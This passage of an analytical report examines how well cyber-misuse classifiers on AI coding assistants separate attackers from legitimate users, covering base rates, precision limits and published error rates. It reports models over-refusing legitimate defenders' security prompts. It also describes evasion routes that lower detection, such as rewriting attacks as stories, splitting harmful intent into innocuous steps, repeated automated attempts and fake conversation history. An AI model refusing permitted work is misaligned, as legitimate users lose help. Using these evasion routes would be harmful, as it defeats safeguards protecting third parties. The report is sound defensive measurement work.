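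More traffic would not narrow the estimate much, because most of the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate. With a million sessions, chance variation in the flag rate is only about 0.015 percentage points either way. Uncertainty about recall also matters less than the false positive rate. If recall were 45% instead of 90%, the middle estimate would double to 0.09%, still well within the range produced by uncertainty about the false positive rate.

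To estimate a base rate of 1 in 10,000 to within half its value, a company would need to measure its false positive rate to within about 0.0045 percentage points, which takes a test set of more than 10 million benign sessions. Worse, someone would have to verify that those sessions are benign. If the company uses ordinary traffic as the test set and assumes that all of it is benign, the measured false positive rate will equal the flag rate, and the formula will give a base rate of zero whatever the true rate is.

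Using a curated set of safe requests avoids this circularity, but detectors often flag real traffic more often than test prompts, as Tehabsim and colleagues found with jailbreaks. The correction would then count the extra false alarms as malicious requests. An old measurement also becomes useless when the threshold changes. Anthropic's false positive rate, for instance, changes whenever the company widens or narrows its safety margin.

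### Labelling a random sample

The direct way to estimate the base rate is to have experts review a random sample of all sessions and count the malicious ones. This requires no assumptions about the classifier, but because misuse is rare, the sample has to be very large. If reviewers examine n sessions and find no malicious ones, they can be 95% confident that the base rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 sessions with no malicious ones among them.

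Measuring the rate takes more work than putting a limit on it. The precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many malicious sessions are found. About 15 give a margin of error of roughly half the estimate, and about 96 reduce it to a fifth.

| True base rate | Sample for a margin of ±50% | Sample for a margin of ±20% |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 15,000 | 96,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 154,000 | 960,000 |
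| 1 in 100,000 | 1.5 million | 9.6 million |

At five minutes a session, labelling 154,000 sessions would take nearly 13,000 hours, or more than six years of one person's work. A company with billions in revenue could afford that, and it could use a language model to filter out the obviously innocent sessions first.

Reviewers also make mistakes, which matters because malicious sessions are so rare. If reviewers wrongly label one benign session in 1,000 as malicious, a sample of 154,000 will contain about 154 false positives and only 15 real cases. Every apparent case would need a second, more thorough investigation that included the account's other activity. An existing Anthropic tool could help by summarising individual interactions, then analysing the summaries for concerns about the account as a whole.

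A company can save much of the labour by sampling unevenly. In a million sessions with a flag rate of 0.60%, reviewing all 6,000 flagged sessions would show how many malicious ones the classifier caught, which sets a minimum for the base rate. Any it missed are among the other 994,000. Reviewers could sample a large share of the sessions that scored just below the threshold and a small share of the rest, then weight the results to match the real traffic. This works well if missed attacks still tend to have suspicious scores. An attack with an ordinary score would be no easier to find than before, and only the sample of low-scoring sessions could reveal it.

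### Three base rates

Without such a sample, the best available starting point is the 670 or so known accounts that misused Claude Code. Converting that count into a rate per session requires two further assumptions. If each account ran 20 malicious sessions before Anthropic banned it, and 4 million weekly users averaged five sessions a week, about 13,400 of the 1.04 billion sessions in a year would be malicious, or roughly 1 in 78,000.

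| Scenario | Base rate per session | Malicious sessions per million | Status |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Low | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | Estimate from known accounts, using assumed session counts |
| Middle | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | Assumption that total misuse is about ten times the known misuse |
| High | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | Assumption that nearly all misuse is missing from the known cases |

The low figure is close to what the known accounts alone imply. It is only a rough estimate, because its inputs include a second-hand user number and two guesses about how often people start a session. The middle figure requires either ten times as many malicious accounts as Guru and colleagues analysed, or the same number of accounts with 200 sessions each. Both seem quite plausible, because the researchers left out banned accounts with too little detail and could not include anyone Anthropic failed to catch.

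The high figure implies about a million malicious sessions a year, or 52,000 accounts with 20 sessions each. That is nearly 80 times the known number, but only 2.4% of the 2.14 million accounts Anthropic banned in 2025, so the ban statistics cannot rule it out. A base rate of 1 in 100 would require 520,000 malicious accounts, about a quarter of that year's bans. Since the bans also cover spam, fraud and users in unsupported countries, that rate looks too high for a general coding assistant, though it could be right for a product that mainly attracts people interested in hacking.

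## What a request reveals about its sender's intent

A base rate of 1 in 10,000 is an average over everything people ask a coding assistant to do. The malicious share of people who send one particular request may be far higher or lower. That share limits how precise a screen can be, however good its classifier is.

### Identical requests

Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant, in the same words, for a working exploit for a known flaw in a web server. Of these, 980 are penetration testers and security students, and 20 are intruders. A classifier that sees only the text cannot distinguish between them. If it flags every request, 20 of its 1,000 flags are right, so its precision is 2%. If it flags half of them at random, it stops about 490 benign users and 10 intruders, so its precision is still about 2%. A bigger model or more training data would not improve this, because the input is the same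 for every sender.

A text-only classifier's precision on a given request is the share of the people sending it who are malicious. Its overall precision is the average of those shares over everything it flags, and the developer can choose only which requests to flag.

A malicious share of 2% already means the text is strong evidence. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, reaching that share requires a likelihood ratio of about 204, more than twice that of the screen in the running example. The split below sorts that example's million sessions, 100 of them malicious, by what the user asks for, to show what a perfect reader of text could do. The split is invented for illustration.

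| What the user asks for | Malicious sessions | Benign sessions | Malicious share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Openly criminal work | 20 | 5 | 80% |
| Dual-use security work | 50 | 2,450 | 2% |
| Ordinary coding | 30 | 997,445 | 0.003% |

The best possible text classifier first flags the group with the highest malicious share. Flagging only the openly criminal sessions gives 80% precision and 20% recall. Adding the dual-use sessions raises recall to 70% but lowers precision to 2.8%. This tradeoff between precision and recall applies to any screen if most attackers ask for things that many legitimate users also want.

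Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, conclude that intent "cannot be reliably deduced in general" from a request alone. One of their examples, a request to scan a private codebase for the OWASP Top 10 (a standard list of common weaknesses in web applications), could be the start of an audit or a break-in. They propose judging requests by their technical content instead, on five properties that include how often legitimate users would be expected to make such a request. That frequency is a sensible stand-in for the mix of senders, but it covers only half of the ratio, because it leaves out how often attackers make the same request. For example, a question about an obsolete operating system is rare among legitimate users and may be just as rare among attackers.

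*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 real prompts from a contest in which American student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts, counting evasive answers as refusals. All the prompts came from defenders, so all 291 refusals were wrong if judged by intent. The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others. Newer models will have different refusal rates, but defenders still have to use attackers' vocabulary to describe an attack.

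Blocking the exploit request can still be right, even though a precision of 2% means that 49 of every 50 people the company stops have done nothing wrong. Under the rule for when a flag is worth acting on, that precision is enough if stopping an intruder averts more than 49 times the harm that stopping a tester causes. A serious exploit seems to meet that condition easily.

### Anthropic's four categories

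Anthropic has published detailed examples for each of the four categories of cyber use that Fable 5's classifiers are trained to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware or other malware, tampering with logs, sabotaging power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, gaining higher privileges on a system | Block it for now |
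| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, log analysis, taking malware apart to study it | Allow it |

The categories range from activities that mostly help attackers to activities that mostly help defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use even some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading detection software, but prohibits them because of the harm they can do.

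Testers and intruders can send identical requests, and this problem is worst in the high-risk category. According to Anthropic, identity and authorization separate the two there, and the text of a request proves neither. The company therefore expects to block this work until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate, which is the idea behind verified access.

Some of the boundaries have little to do with intent. Looking for vulnerabilities counts as high-risk if other widely available models could not find the flaw, and as low-risk otherwise. A request can therefore change category when a competitor releases a better model, and nobody may know how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it. Other boundaries depend on purposes that a user may never mention. Debugging malware is prohibited and reverse engineering it is benign, but an analyst trying to run a sample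 in a laboratory and the person who wrote it might both ask why the program crashes.

### The safety margin and two meanings of "false positive"

Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of probably benign requests as a safety margin, and this band overlaps considerably with low-risk dual use. Classifier scores are noisy, so some harmful requests look slightly safer than they are, and the margin catches more of those. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes Anthropic describing the resulting guardrails as "still stricter than would be ideal".

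The margin also helps protect against jailbreaks, because a trick that gets a request just past the classifier will often unlock only something in the margin, which was unlikely to do harm anyway. Anthropic says the bypass that Amazon's researchers found was of this kind. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the one exploit demonstration in the researchers' report.

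When a developer deliberately blocks some harmless requests, "false positive" can mean either that the classifier stopped someone who meant no harm or that it blocked something its developers wanted to allow. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* uses the first meaning, since its false positives include legitimate biology questions that the company knowingly chose to block. The system card for Fable 5.1 uses the second.

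The choice of meaning can greatly change the reported precision. The running example has 10,089 flagged sessions, 90 of them malicious. Suppose that the policy covers everything the 90 attackers asked for, and that the other 9,999 sessions divide as follows (this split is also invented).

| Flagged sessions | Number | Wrong by intent? | Wrong by policy? |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | No | No |
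| Authorised testing and exploit work | 3,000 | Yes | No |
| Harmless requests in the safety margin | 5,000 | Yes | No |
| Ordinary coding outside the margin | 1,999 | Yes | Yes |

On the same day, the same screen had a precision of 0.9% judged by intent and 80% judged by policy, because 8,090 of its flags were ones the developers wanted. Its false positive rate was 1% by intent and about 0.2% by policy. If the policy count treats the margin as error, which is also defensible, precision is 31%.

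Engineers should count by policy to check whether a classifier has learned its policy. But readers can learn very little from that count about the people who were flagged, and a company can improve it without helping any users. If Anthropic widened the margin to include the 1,999 ordinary coding sessions, precision by policy would rise to 100%, but the same people would still be blocked. A published false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the company also says how it treats the margin.

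### How far experts agree

When malicious and benign senders make identical requests, this limits a classifier's precision only if precision is measured by the sender's intent. If it is measured by whether the request violates a policy, a classifier could in principle be perfect, but only if people can agree on what the policy covers, and they often can't for borderline requests.

In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) had three security experts rate requests for proofs of concept, which are small demonstrations that a flaw is real, for 430 software vulnerabilities. The experts scored how close a minimal demonstration would bring someone to a usable attack, from 1 (it only shows that the bug exists) to 4 (it works as an attack with trivial changes). Two experts rating the same request gave the same score 52.5% of the time. They agreed on whether it was safe (1 or 2) or risky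 (3 or 4) in 82.4% of comparisons, while two people guessing at random, in proportion to the final labels, would agree on this about 54% of the time.

The scores do measure something, since an AI agent running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced a working exploit for 26 of 27 vulnerabilities when the researchers gave it a level-4 demonstration, compared with 15 of 27 without one. But if one expert's labels were treated as correct, a second expert classifying the same requests would appear to be wrong about 18% of the time. A developer who reports an error rate far below that on requests of this kind has probably either left out the contested cases or trained the classifier to imitate particular labellers.

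Proof-of-concept requests lie on the boundary by design, so experts would agree much more often about everyday coding. But the experts were told to ignore any stated purpose, such as research or authorised testing. They therefore disagreed about technical content alone, and guessing the sender's intent would have been harder.

Benchmarks can understate disagreement by excluding the requests that cause it. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) started with 300 candidate questions from a public security forum and kept the 150 that three experts all accepted after discussion. Some of the rest may have been dropped for other reasons, such as being unclear, but the procedure excluded every case the experts could not resolve. A detector will tend to look better on the remaining questions than on live traffic.

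Most test sets do not report agreement on their labels. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed thirteen public collections of malicious-code prompts, and none gave a standard agreement statistic for its refusal labels. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) does measure agreement, using five AI models as judges. They were unanimous on 69.3% of 3,133 prompts, although much of the shortfall came from judges that failed to return a valid label. When all five returned one, they were unanimous 87% of the time. However, the judges had the easier task of deciding whether a prompt asked for runnable code or only for knowledge.

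### Harmful requests without harmful words

An attacker can ask for help with an attack without mentioning it. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail*, studied requests that describe a series of legitimate-looking operations but leave out what they accomplish together. They divided cybersecurity into a hierarchy of topics and generated about 2,200 of these requests across the hierarchy. A panel of language models checked that each request would enable real harm without stating the harm. The researchers tested nine AI agents on the requests in OpenHands, a framework for running coding agents.

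Safety varied widely between areas of cybersecurity, so a good result in one area is a poor guide to the others. Checking each step the agent took caught significantly more harmful cases than relying on the agent to refuse the initial prompt, though it still missed a non-trivial share. Having the agent first imagine its sequence of actions and their likely consequences achieved a meaningful part of that improvement without running any code.

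The dataset contains only requests that the judges considered harmful, so the detection rate on it measures recall. Precision would depend on how many administrators and testers ask for the same operations. Removing the explicit intent makes high precision harder to achieve, since the remaining wording is closer to what a legitimate user would write. The gain from checking each step still matters because it suggests that an agent's actions can reveal what the opening request does not.

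### What context adds

The name of the target and the accompanying conversation, files and command output can distinguish people who type the same request. If a screen also reads this context, the bound applies to the whole input, not just the request.

Knowing the target of an attack could make screening much more precise. Suppose that 900 of the 980 legitimate senders are working on practice machines or their own systems, while the other 80 are testers attacking clients' live systems, and all 20 intruders are attacking live systems too. A classifier that could reliably identify the target would flag only the 100 live cases, raising precision from 2% to 20% without missing an intruder. The remaining 80 errors are harder to remove, because a hired tester and an intruder both attack somebody else's system. If half the intruders disguised their targets as practice machines, precision would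 fall to 11% and the screen would catch only ten of the 20.

Current models are poor at identifying targets. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, found that models tend to rely on the address as written, which may not match the system behind it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused when a harmless dummy server appeared under a real organisation's address, but never refused when the researchers inserted vulnerable pages into real production websites. Across eight models, agents examined the target and then refused, as the researchers wanted, in only 18 of 800 runs on those websites. Jones and colleagues recommend that agents investigate a target before deciding whether to refuse, but accept that an agent cannot reliably verify authorization.

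A stated purpose is weaker evidence, since anyone can type one. Saebo and colleagues added introductions to the requests in a 50-task subset, presenting the work as a course assignment, defensive engineering, a penetration test or a benchmark. Three of the five models they tested hardly changed their behavior. Claude Opus 5.5 helped with fewer safe requests, and GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky ones, so the introductions did not help any model tell safe requests from risky ones. In the student competition, models refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned authorization and 11.6% of the others. When Campbell and colleagues removed the mention from those prompts, the rate fell to 13.7%, so the models seem to have treated the mention, which was true, as a sign of deception.

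Conversation history affects how models respond to requests. Yang and colleagues gave eight models 50 ambiguous requests, either alone or after an invented exchange in which the assistant had already accepted or refused the same request. The models complied fully 75.3% of the time with no history, 81.0% after the invented acceptances and 57.8% after the invented refusals. In a smaller test, even an invented acceptance of an unrelated request produced more compliance than a refusal did. Because the researchers wrote the histories, these differences did not reflect who was asking. If a screen reacts to history in this way, the history will introduce errors as well as information.

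Genuine history may be more useful, but the evidence is limited. Saebo and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Terra keep its earlier work on a vulnerability as it moved from analysis to demonstration to exploit. With that history, it refused 41 times, compared with 44 when each stage began afresh, and was slightly less likely to refuse the risky requests. They tested only one model, in a single run of 50 tasks.

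These experiments show that models use context badly, not that context is uninformative. A classifier trained on whole sessions with known outcomes might do much better, and the results from checking each step support this. The most useful context would be whatever is hard to fake. Suppose 60% of testers and 6% of intruders mention a signed contract. A mention is then ten-to-one evidence of innocence, but only until intruders learn that it gets them answers and mention contracts as often as testers do. Attackers adapt the wording of their requests in the same way, so recall in use is lower than recall on a fixed test.

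## Measured error rates of misuse classifiers

Google DeepMind (January 2026) and Reflection AI (November 2026) published the most detailed error rates for cyber-misuse classifiers. Both compared activation probes with language models that read the conversation text. In both sets of results, a single classifier's false positive rate could be ten or more times higher on one set of harmless requests than on another.

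### The Iris Cyber Probe

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the Iris Cyber Probe, a classifier with about 350,000 parameters that reads the internal states of Beam, Reflection AI's language model. The probe updates its score after every token (the word-sized pieces of text a model reads and writes), so it can raise an alarm partway through a reply.

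The researchers trained it on 52,387 conversations between users and AI agents. Some came from deployment, some from two outside suppliers (Gray Swan and Handshake), and the rest from an automated red teamer, a language model that plays the attacker. They tested it on another 6,282 conversations, 2,828 of which contained something harmful. Each of these conversations corresponds roughly to a session.

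A language model, acting as judge, wrote all the labels. It split each conversation into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and answered a fixed series of policy questions about every chunk. A chunk received a label only if every possible path through the questions led to the same answer. Fewer than one test chunk in 1,000 was left unlabelled. Saebo and colleagues found that human experts are much less certain about borderline requests, so this low rate is probably better evidence that the judge was consistent than that it was right. The error rates measure agreement with the judge, so an attack that both the judge and the probe miss is counted as correctly cleared.

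Alfano and colleagues report results at two thresholds, one chosen to flag at most 1% of the benign conversations in a separate validation set and the other at most 5%.

| Test data | Unit | Recall, 1% setting | False positive rate, 1% setting | Recall, 5% setting | False positive rate, 5% setting |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Main test | Chunk | 65.0% | 1.59% | 93.1% | 10.83% |
| Main test | Session | 80.2% | 0.98% | 94.1% | 5.44% |
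| Synthetic part of main test | Session | 92.1% | 0.21% | 97.8% | 2.48% |
| Deployment part of main test | Session | 72.7% | 1.32% | 92.5% | 6.93% |
| Ordinary coding | Session | – | 0.09% | – | 0.56% |
| Isolated cyber requests | Request | 67.6% | 2.00% | 78.7% | 5.73% |

In the paper's main result, the probe detects 93.1% of harmful chunks when set to flag at most 5% of benign conversations. Detection is measured by chunk, but the false positive limit is set by conversation. The probe flagged 5.44% of benign test conversations, while its false positive rate by chunk is 10.83%, about twice as high.

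Nearly all the chunk-level false alarms occur in conversations that also contain real misuse. The probe flagged 21.0% of the benign chunks in those conversations, compared with 0.80% of the chunks in wholly benign ones. When the researchers read some of the flagged chunks from harmful conversations, many seemed to contain harm that the judge had missed. The 10.83% figure is therefore probably too high, and the session figures are a better guide to how often the probe flags innocent users.

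The 5.44% rate mostly reflects the researchers' choice of a threshold that would produce about 5%. Their finding is the probe's recall at that rate. The stricter threshold lowers recall by session by 14 percentage points but raises the likelihood ratio from about 17 to 82.

Recall by session also counts late flags as detections. In 795 of the 2,828 harmful conversations (28%), the first flag came after the first harmful chunk. A late flag can still stop the rest of an attack or prompt a review of the account, but by then the model may already have supplied an exploit.

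The probe did much better on synthetic conversations than on those from deployment. At the 1% setting, its likelihood ratio was about 440 on the synthetic part of the test and 55 on the deployment part, so a test on synthetic attacks alone would have overstated the ratio for deployment conversations about eightfold. A version trained only on synthetic conversations also did much worse on the other sources. About 45% of the deployment conversations contain something harmful, so they aren't a random sample of traffic either.

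The researchers also replayed attacks recorded by Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan. Shade had succeeded against Beam in 1,282 of 15,507 attempts, or 8.27%. At the 5% setting, the probe would have flagged all but 87 of those successes before the reply ended, cutting the success rate to 0.56%.

The probe's recall was 93% per attempt, but an attacker can try again. Shade pursued 88 harmful goals and achieved 77 of them at least once without the probe. With the probe, it would still have achieved 16. Shade received no feedback from the probe, and an attacker who could see which attempts the probe blocked would presumably do better.

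### The same probe on ordinary programming

Most people who use a coding assistant are not discussing attacks. To see how often the probe would interrupt them, Alfano and colleagues ran it on 3,217 benign sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real users' work with coding agents. Some sessions were about a million tokens long, so the probe had many chances to flag them wrongly.

At the 5% setting, the classifier flagged 18 sessions, or 0.56%. At the 1% setting, it flagged three, or about 0.09%. Both rates are about a tenth of the rates on the benign conversations in the main test, which the researchers had chosen to be challenging. The weights and the threshold at each setting were the same in both tests, so the difference comes entirely from what the users were doing.

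The lower rate is more relevant to a general coding assistant, but this test included no malicious sessions, so it can't measure recall. Calculating a likelihood ratio therefore requires taking recall from other data. With the 92.5% from the deployment conversations, the ratio at the 5% setting is about 165. This assumes that attackers who use a coding assistant resemble those in the main test, which nobody has checked.

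The paper reports a false positive rate of 0.56%, with a standard error of 0.13 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.35% to 0.88%, so the true likelihood ratio could easily be anywhere from 105 to 264, even if the borrowed recall figure is exactly right.

### Probes compared with language models

Alfano and colleagues compared the probe with three general-purpose language models, GLM-5.3 Flash, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They gave each model the cyber policy and asked it to score one chunk at a time, with the earlier conversation as context. Kimi K3 did best of the three at the 5% setting, finding 72.7% of harmful chunks, 20 percentage points below the probe's rate.

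Most of this lead disappears at the session level. Kimi K3 flagged 92.6% of harmful conversations and 5.85% of benign ones, compared with 94.1% and 5.44% for the probe. At this setting, the probe is mainly better at finding where in a conversation the harm occurs. That matters much more to a company that wants to interrupt one step and let the rest of the session continue than to one that blocks or reviews whole sessions. The probe's session-level lead is larger at the 1% setting, where it caught 80.2% of harmful conversations and the best language model caught 73.3%.

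The language models did better than the probe on ordinary coding. At the 5% setting, GLM-5.3 Flash flagged none of the 3,217 sessions, Kimi K3 flagged one and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash flagged three, while the probe flagged 18. But the setup favoured the language models, because each judged the session as a whole (or a few large parts of it), while the probe scored every token and flagged the session if even one score was bad. The paper reports no recall for language models used in this way, so they may also have missed more attacks.

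The comparison on isolated requests was fairer. It used 1,000 harmful requests and 750 benign security requests from CyberSecEval, a set of tests published by Meta, and kept the thresholds from the earlier validation.

| Classifier | Recall, 1% setting | Benign requests flagged, 1% setting | Recall, 5% setting | Benign requests flagged, 5% setting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 67.6% | 15 of 750 (2.00%) | 78.7% | 43 of 750 (5.73%) |
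| GLM-5.3 Flash | 62.2% | 2 of 750 (0.27%) | 76.7% | 25 of 750 (3.33%) |
| Kimi K3 | 57.6% | 1 of 750 (0.13%) | 75.5% | 22 of 750 (2.93%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.7% | 1 of 750 (0.13%) | 74.8% | 17 of 750 (2.27%) |

With thresholds meant to flag 1% of benign conversations, the probe caught ten percentage points more of the harmful requests than Kimi K3 but flagged 15 times as many benign ones. When misuse is rare, the extra detections don't justify the extra false positives, because precision depends far more on the false positive rate than on recall. The thresholds also transferred poorly to these requests, since the probe flagged 2% of the benign ones and Kimi K3 flagged about 0.1%, rather than the intended 1%.

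### Google's tests for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested classifiers for detecting cyber misuse in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini products. Their error table is unusually informative because it lists each of four kinds of benign prompts and five kinds of attack separately.

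The ordinary coding prompts came from random user traffic with personal information removed. The researchers made very long prompts, averaging more than 900,000 tokens, by surrounding these requests with public code. Security specialists picked short benign prompts that look like attacks, such as requests to explain how intruders got into the credit bureau Equifax in 2017 or to review code for weaknesses. The benign security conversations were synthetic and imitated attacks that build up over several turns.

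The table compares two Gemini models, which judged the prompts by reading them, with the probe that the researchers selected for further study.

| Test set | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Selected probe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **False positive rate** | | | |
| Ordinary coding prompts | 0.25% | 0.20% | 0.7% |
| Very long coding prompts | 0.74% | 0.25% | 1.23% |
| Benign security prompts | 14.09% | 6.71% | 6.71% |
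| Benign security conversations | 19.67% | 13.11% | 11.48% |
| **Recall** | | | |
| Short attacks | 91.4% | 84.0% | 91.4% |
| Very long attacks | 93.9% | 86.6% | 97.0% |
| Attacks over several turns | 86.5% | 79.2% | 73.7% |
| Known jailbreaks | 91.3% | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 79.4% | 66.1% | 57.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.25% of ordinary coding prompts (the paper's main table rounds this to 0.3%) and 14.09% of benign security prompts, a rate 56 times as high. Its recall on short attacks was 91.4%, so the likelihood ratio of a flag was about 366 against ordinary coding prompts but only 6.5 against benign security prompts. A flag is therefore weak evidence of malicious intent when the user asks about security as part of their job.

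A single average would hide this. If 1% of benign prompts concern security and the two rates apply to live traffic, the overall false positive rate is about 0.39%, and security prompts account for 36% of the false alarms. If security makes up 5% of benign prompts, the overall rate is 0.94% and security prompts account for 75% of the false alarms. A change in customers could therefore more than double a company's average false positive rate without any change to the classifier.

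Newer models will probably have lower error rates than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which dates from 2025. Kramár and colleagues suspect that some of the mistakes come from mislabelled examples. Newer models and corrected labels are unlikely to close a gap of this size, because attackers and defenders often want the same answers.

### What the weights imply

A probe produces a score, so someone has to choose the threshold for flagging a prompt. Kramár and colleagues chose it by minimising a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false positives among ordinary prompts, 5 on missed attacks and 2 on false positives among benign security prompts. They wanted to flag ordinary prompts almost never, but found it acceptable to flag an occasional benign security prompt. The validation data they used to set thresholds contained no benign security prompts, so only the first two weights affected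 the choice.

Those two weights make one extra percentage point of false positives count as much as a loss of ten points of recall. In a million prompts with 100 malicious ones, a point of false positives is about 10,000 false alarms, and ten points of recall are ten attacks, so one missed attack counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms. If only ten of the million prompts were malicious, the same weights would make one missed attack count as much as about 10,000 false alarms. A company therefore needs some idea of the base rate to choose weights that reflect how much it cares about each kind of mistake.

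Kramár and colleagues originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1, and their paper also reports those results. Compared with the final weight of 5, the original weight lowered the false positive rate of the selected type of probe from 0.7% to 0.21% on ordinary coding prompts and from 6.71% to 2.01% on benign security prompts. It also raised the share of short attacks the probe missed from 8.58% to 16.71%, and the share of attacks rewritten as stories from 42.46% to 69.61%. The researchers judged that too many misses and raised the weight. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, with the original weight, one missed attack counts as much as about 200 false alarms, and many people would consider a serious intrusion worse than that.

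### Flag rates in production

Companies publish much less about classifiers that run on live traffic. The best-known figure comes from Anthropic, which reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. This is a flag rate, which includes correct flags, so it isn't directly comparable to the Iris Cyber Probe's 5.44% false positive rate.

Those correct flags make little difference when misuse is rare. The bigger problem is that the total covers far more than cyberattacks. At launch, Anthropic had Fable 5 fall back to the weaker model on most requests about biology and chemistry, whether or not they looked dangerous. The Fable 5 system card also lists classifiers for work on frontier AI development, and it is unclear whether the 5% includes them. Anthropic has not split the total by subject, so the rate for cybersecurity alone could be anywhere below 5%.

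The figure, which came from early data in June 2026, also went out of date quickly. By the time the model returned in July, Anthropic had trained a stricter cyber classifier, which should have raised the rate. An August update to the biology safeguards should have lowered it, since the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests.

Fable 5.1 came out in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports, from the company's post on X, that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Interventions per session is yet another unit, and a cut in it doesn't determine how many sessions are affected. Suppose that 5 sessions in 100 have four interventions each, 20 in all. A 60% cut leaves eight, which could be two sessions with four each (2% of sessions affected) or five sessions with one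 or two each (5%).

Pogorelec reports a cut of the same size from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2. If both cuts apply to all users and the share of affected sessions fell in proportion, a launch rate below 5% would become less than 2% with Fable 5.1 and less than 0.8% with Fable 5.2. These upper limits rest on generous assumptions and ignore July's stricter classifier. Still, they are probably the closest anyone outside the company can get to a current cyber flag rate.

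Anthropic's test results for Fable 5.1 separate the two kinds of error better. The classifiers flagged essentially everything in its set of harmful cyber requests, so that test can no longer measure small improvements. To study false positives, Anthropic took cyber-related traffic from two older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model select the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5 did, but more than Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5. Like Google's benign security prompts, these sessions are close to the boundary, so their block rate should be much higher than the rate for ordinary programmers' sessions.

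The company built its test of vulnerability finding from traffic that its own monitoring probes had picked up. This is a sensible way to collect rare material, but the test omits any attack the probes missed, so measured recall may be higher than actual recall.

OpenAI has disclosed less. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it warned that the model's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for cyber misuse, but gave no error rate, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI's safety overview describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at handling unsafe requests and avoiding unnecessary refusals. That comparison concerns the model's own behaviour, so it gives no error rate for the separate checks that run alongside it.

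Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI believes that the production safeguards it had at the time would have prevented an incident involving Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. This single case is weak evidence of recall, because a screen that catches half of all attacks would pass a test with one attack half the time.

### How many clean sessions a test needs

A classifier that flags nothing in a benign test set may still have a false positive rate above zero. If its true rate is f and the n benign cases are independent, the probability of no false alarms is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−fn) when f is small. That probability falls to 5% when fn is about 3. Zero false alarms in n cases therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3/n.

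The same rule limits what reviewers can learn from a random sample with no malicious sessions. The table applies it to the benign test sets above to show the best result each could have produced. Three of the set sizes are inferred from the published percentages, because nearly all of those percentages are multiples of the same fraction.

| Benign test set | Cases | Limit if none had been flagged |
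|---|---:|---:|
| Gray Swan conversations (Alfano and colleagues) | 57, inferred | 5.3% |
| Security conversations (Kramár and colleagues) | 61, inferred | 4.9% |
| Security prompts (Kramár and colleagues) | 149, inferred | 2.0% |
| CyberSecEval requests (Alfano and colleagues) | 750 | 0.40% |
| Very long coding prompts (Kramár and colleagues) | 812 | 0.37% |
| SWE-chat sessions (Alfano and colleagues) | 3,217 | 0.09% |
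| Ordinary coding prompts (Kramár and colleagues) | 33,132 | 0.009% |

Showing that a false positive rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 benign cases with no false alarms. GLM-5.3 Flash made no errors on 3,217 coding sessions, which is compatible with a false positive rate of nearly 1 in 1,000. (Alfano and colleagues give the upper limit as 0.12% because they use a slightly more cautious formula.) At a rate of nearly 1 in 1,000, a service with a million benign sessions would see about 900 false alarms.

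The sets of benign security material are smaller still, and they cover the users whom classifiers wrongly flag most often. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 14.09% appears to be 21 prompts out of 149, which gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 21%. The Iris Cyber Probe flagged 19.30% of the benign Gray Swan conversations at the 5% setting, which is consistent with 11 out of 57. These tests are large enough to show that the rates are high, but far too small to compare two classifiers whose rates differ by a few percentage points.

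Low rates are harder to estimate precisely than high ones. Kimi K3's false positive rate of 0.13% on CyberSecEval comes from a single flagged prompt out of 750. The 95% interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.75%, so with its recall of 57.6% the likelihood ratio could be as low as 77 or as high as 2,400. If that one prompt had scored slightly lower, the measured rate would have been zero and the measured likelihood ratio infinite. Recall adds much less uncertainty, because with 1,000 harmful requests its standard error is only about 1.6 percentage points.

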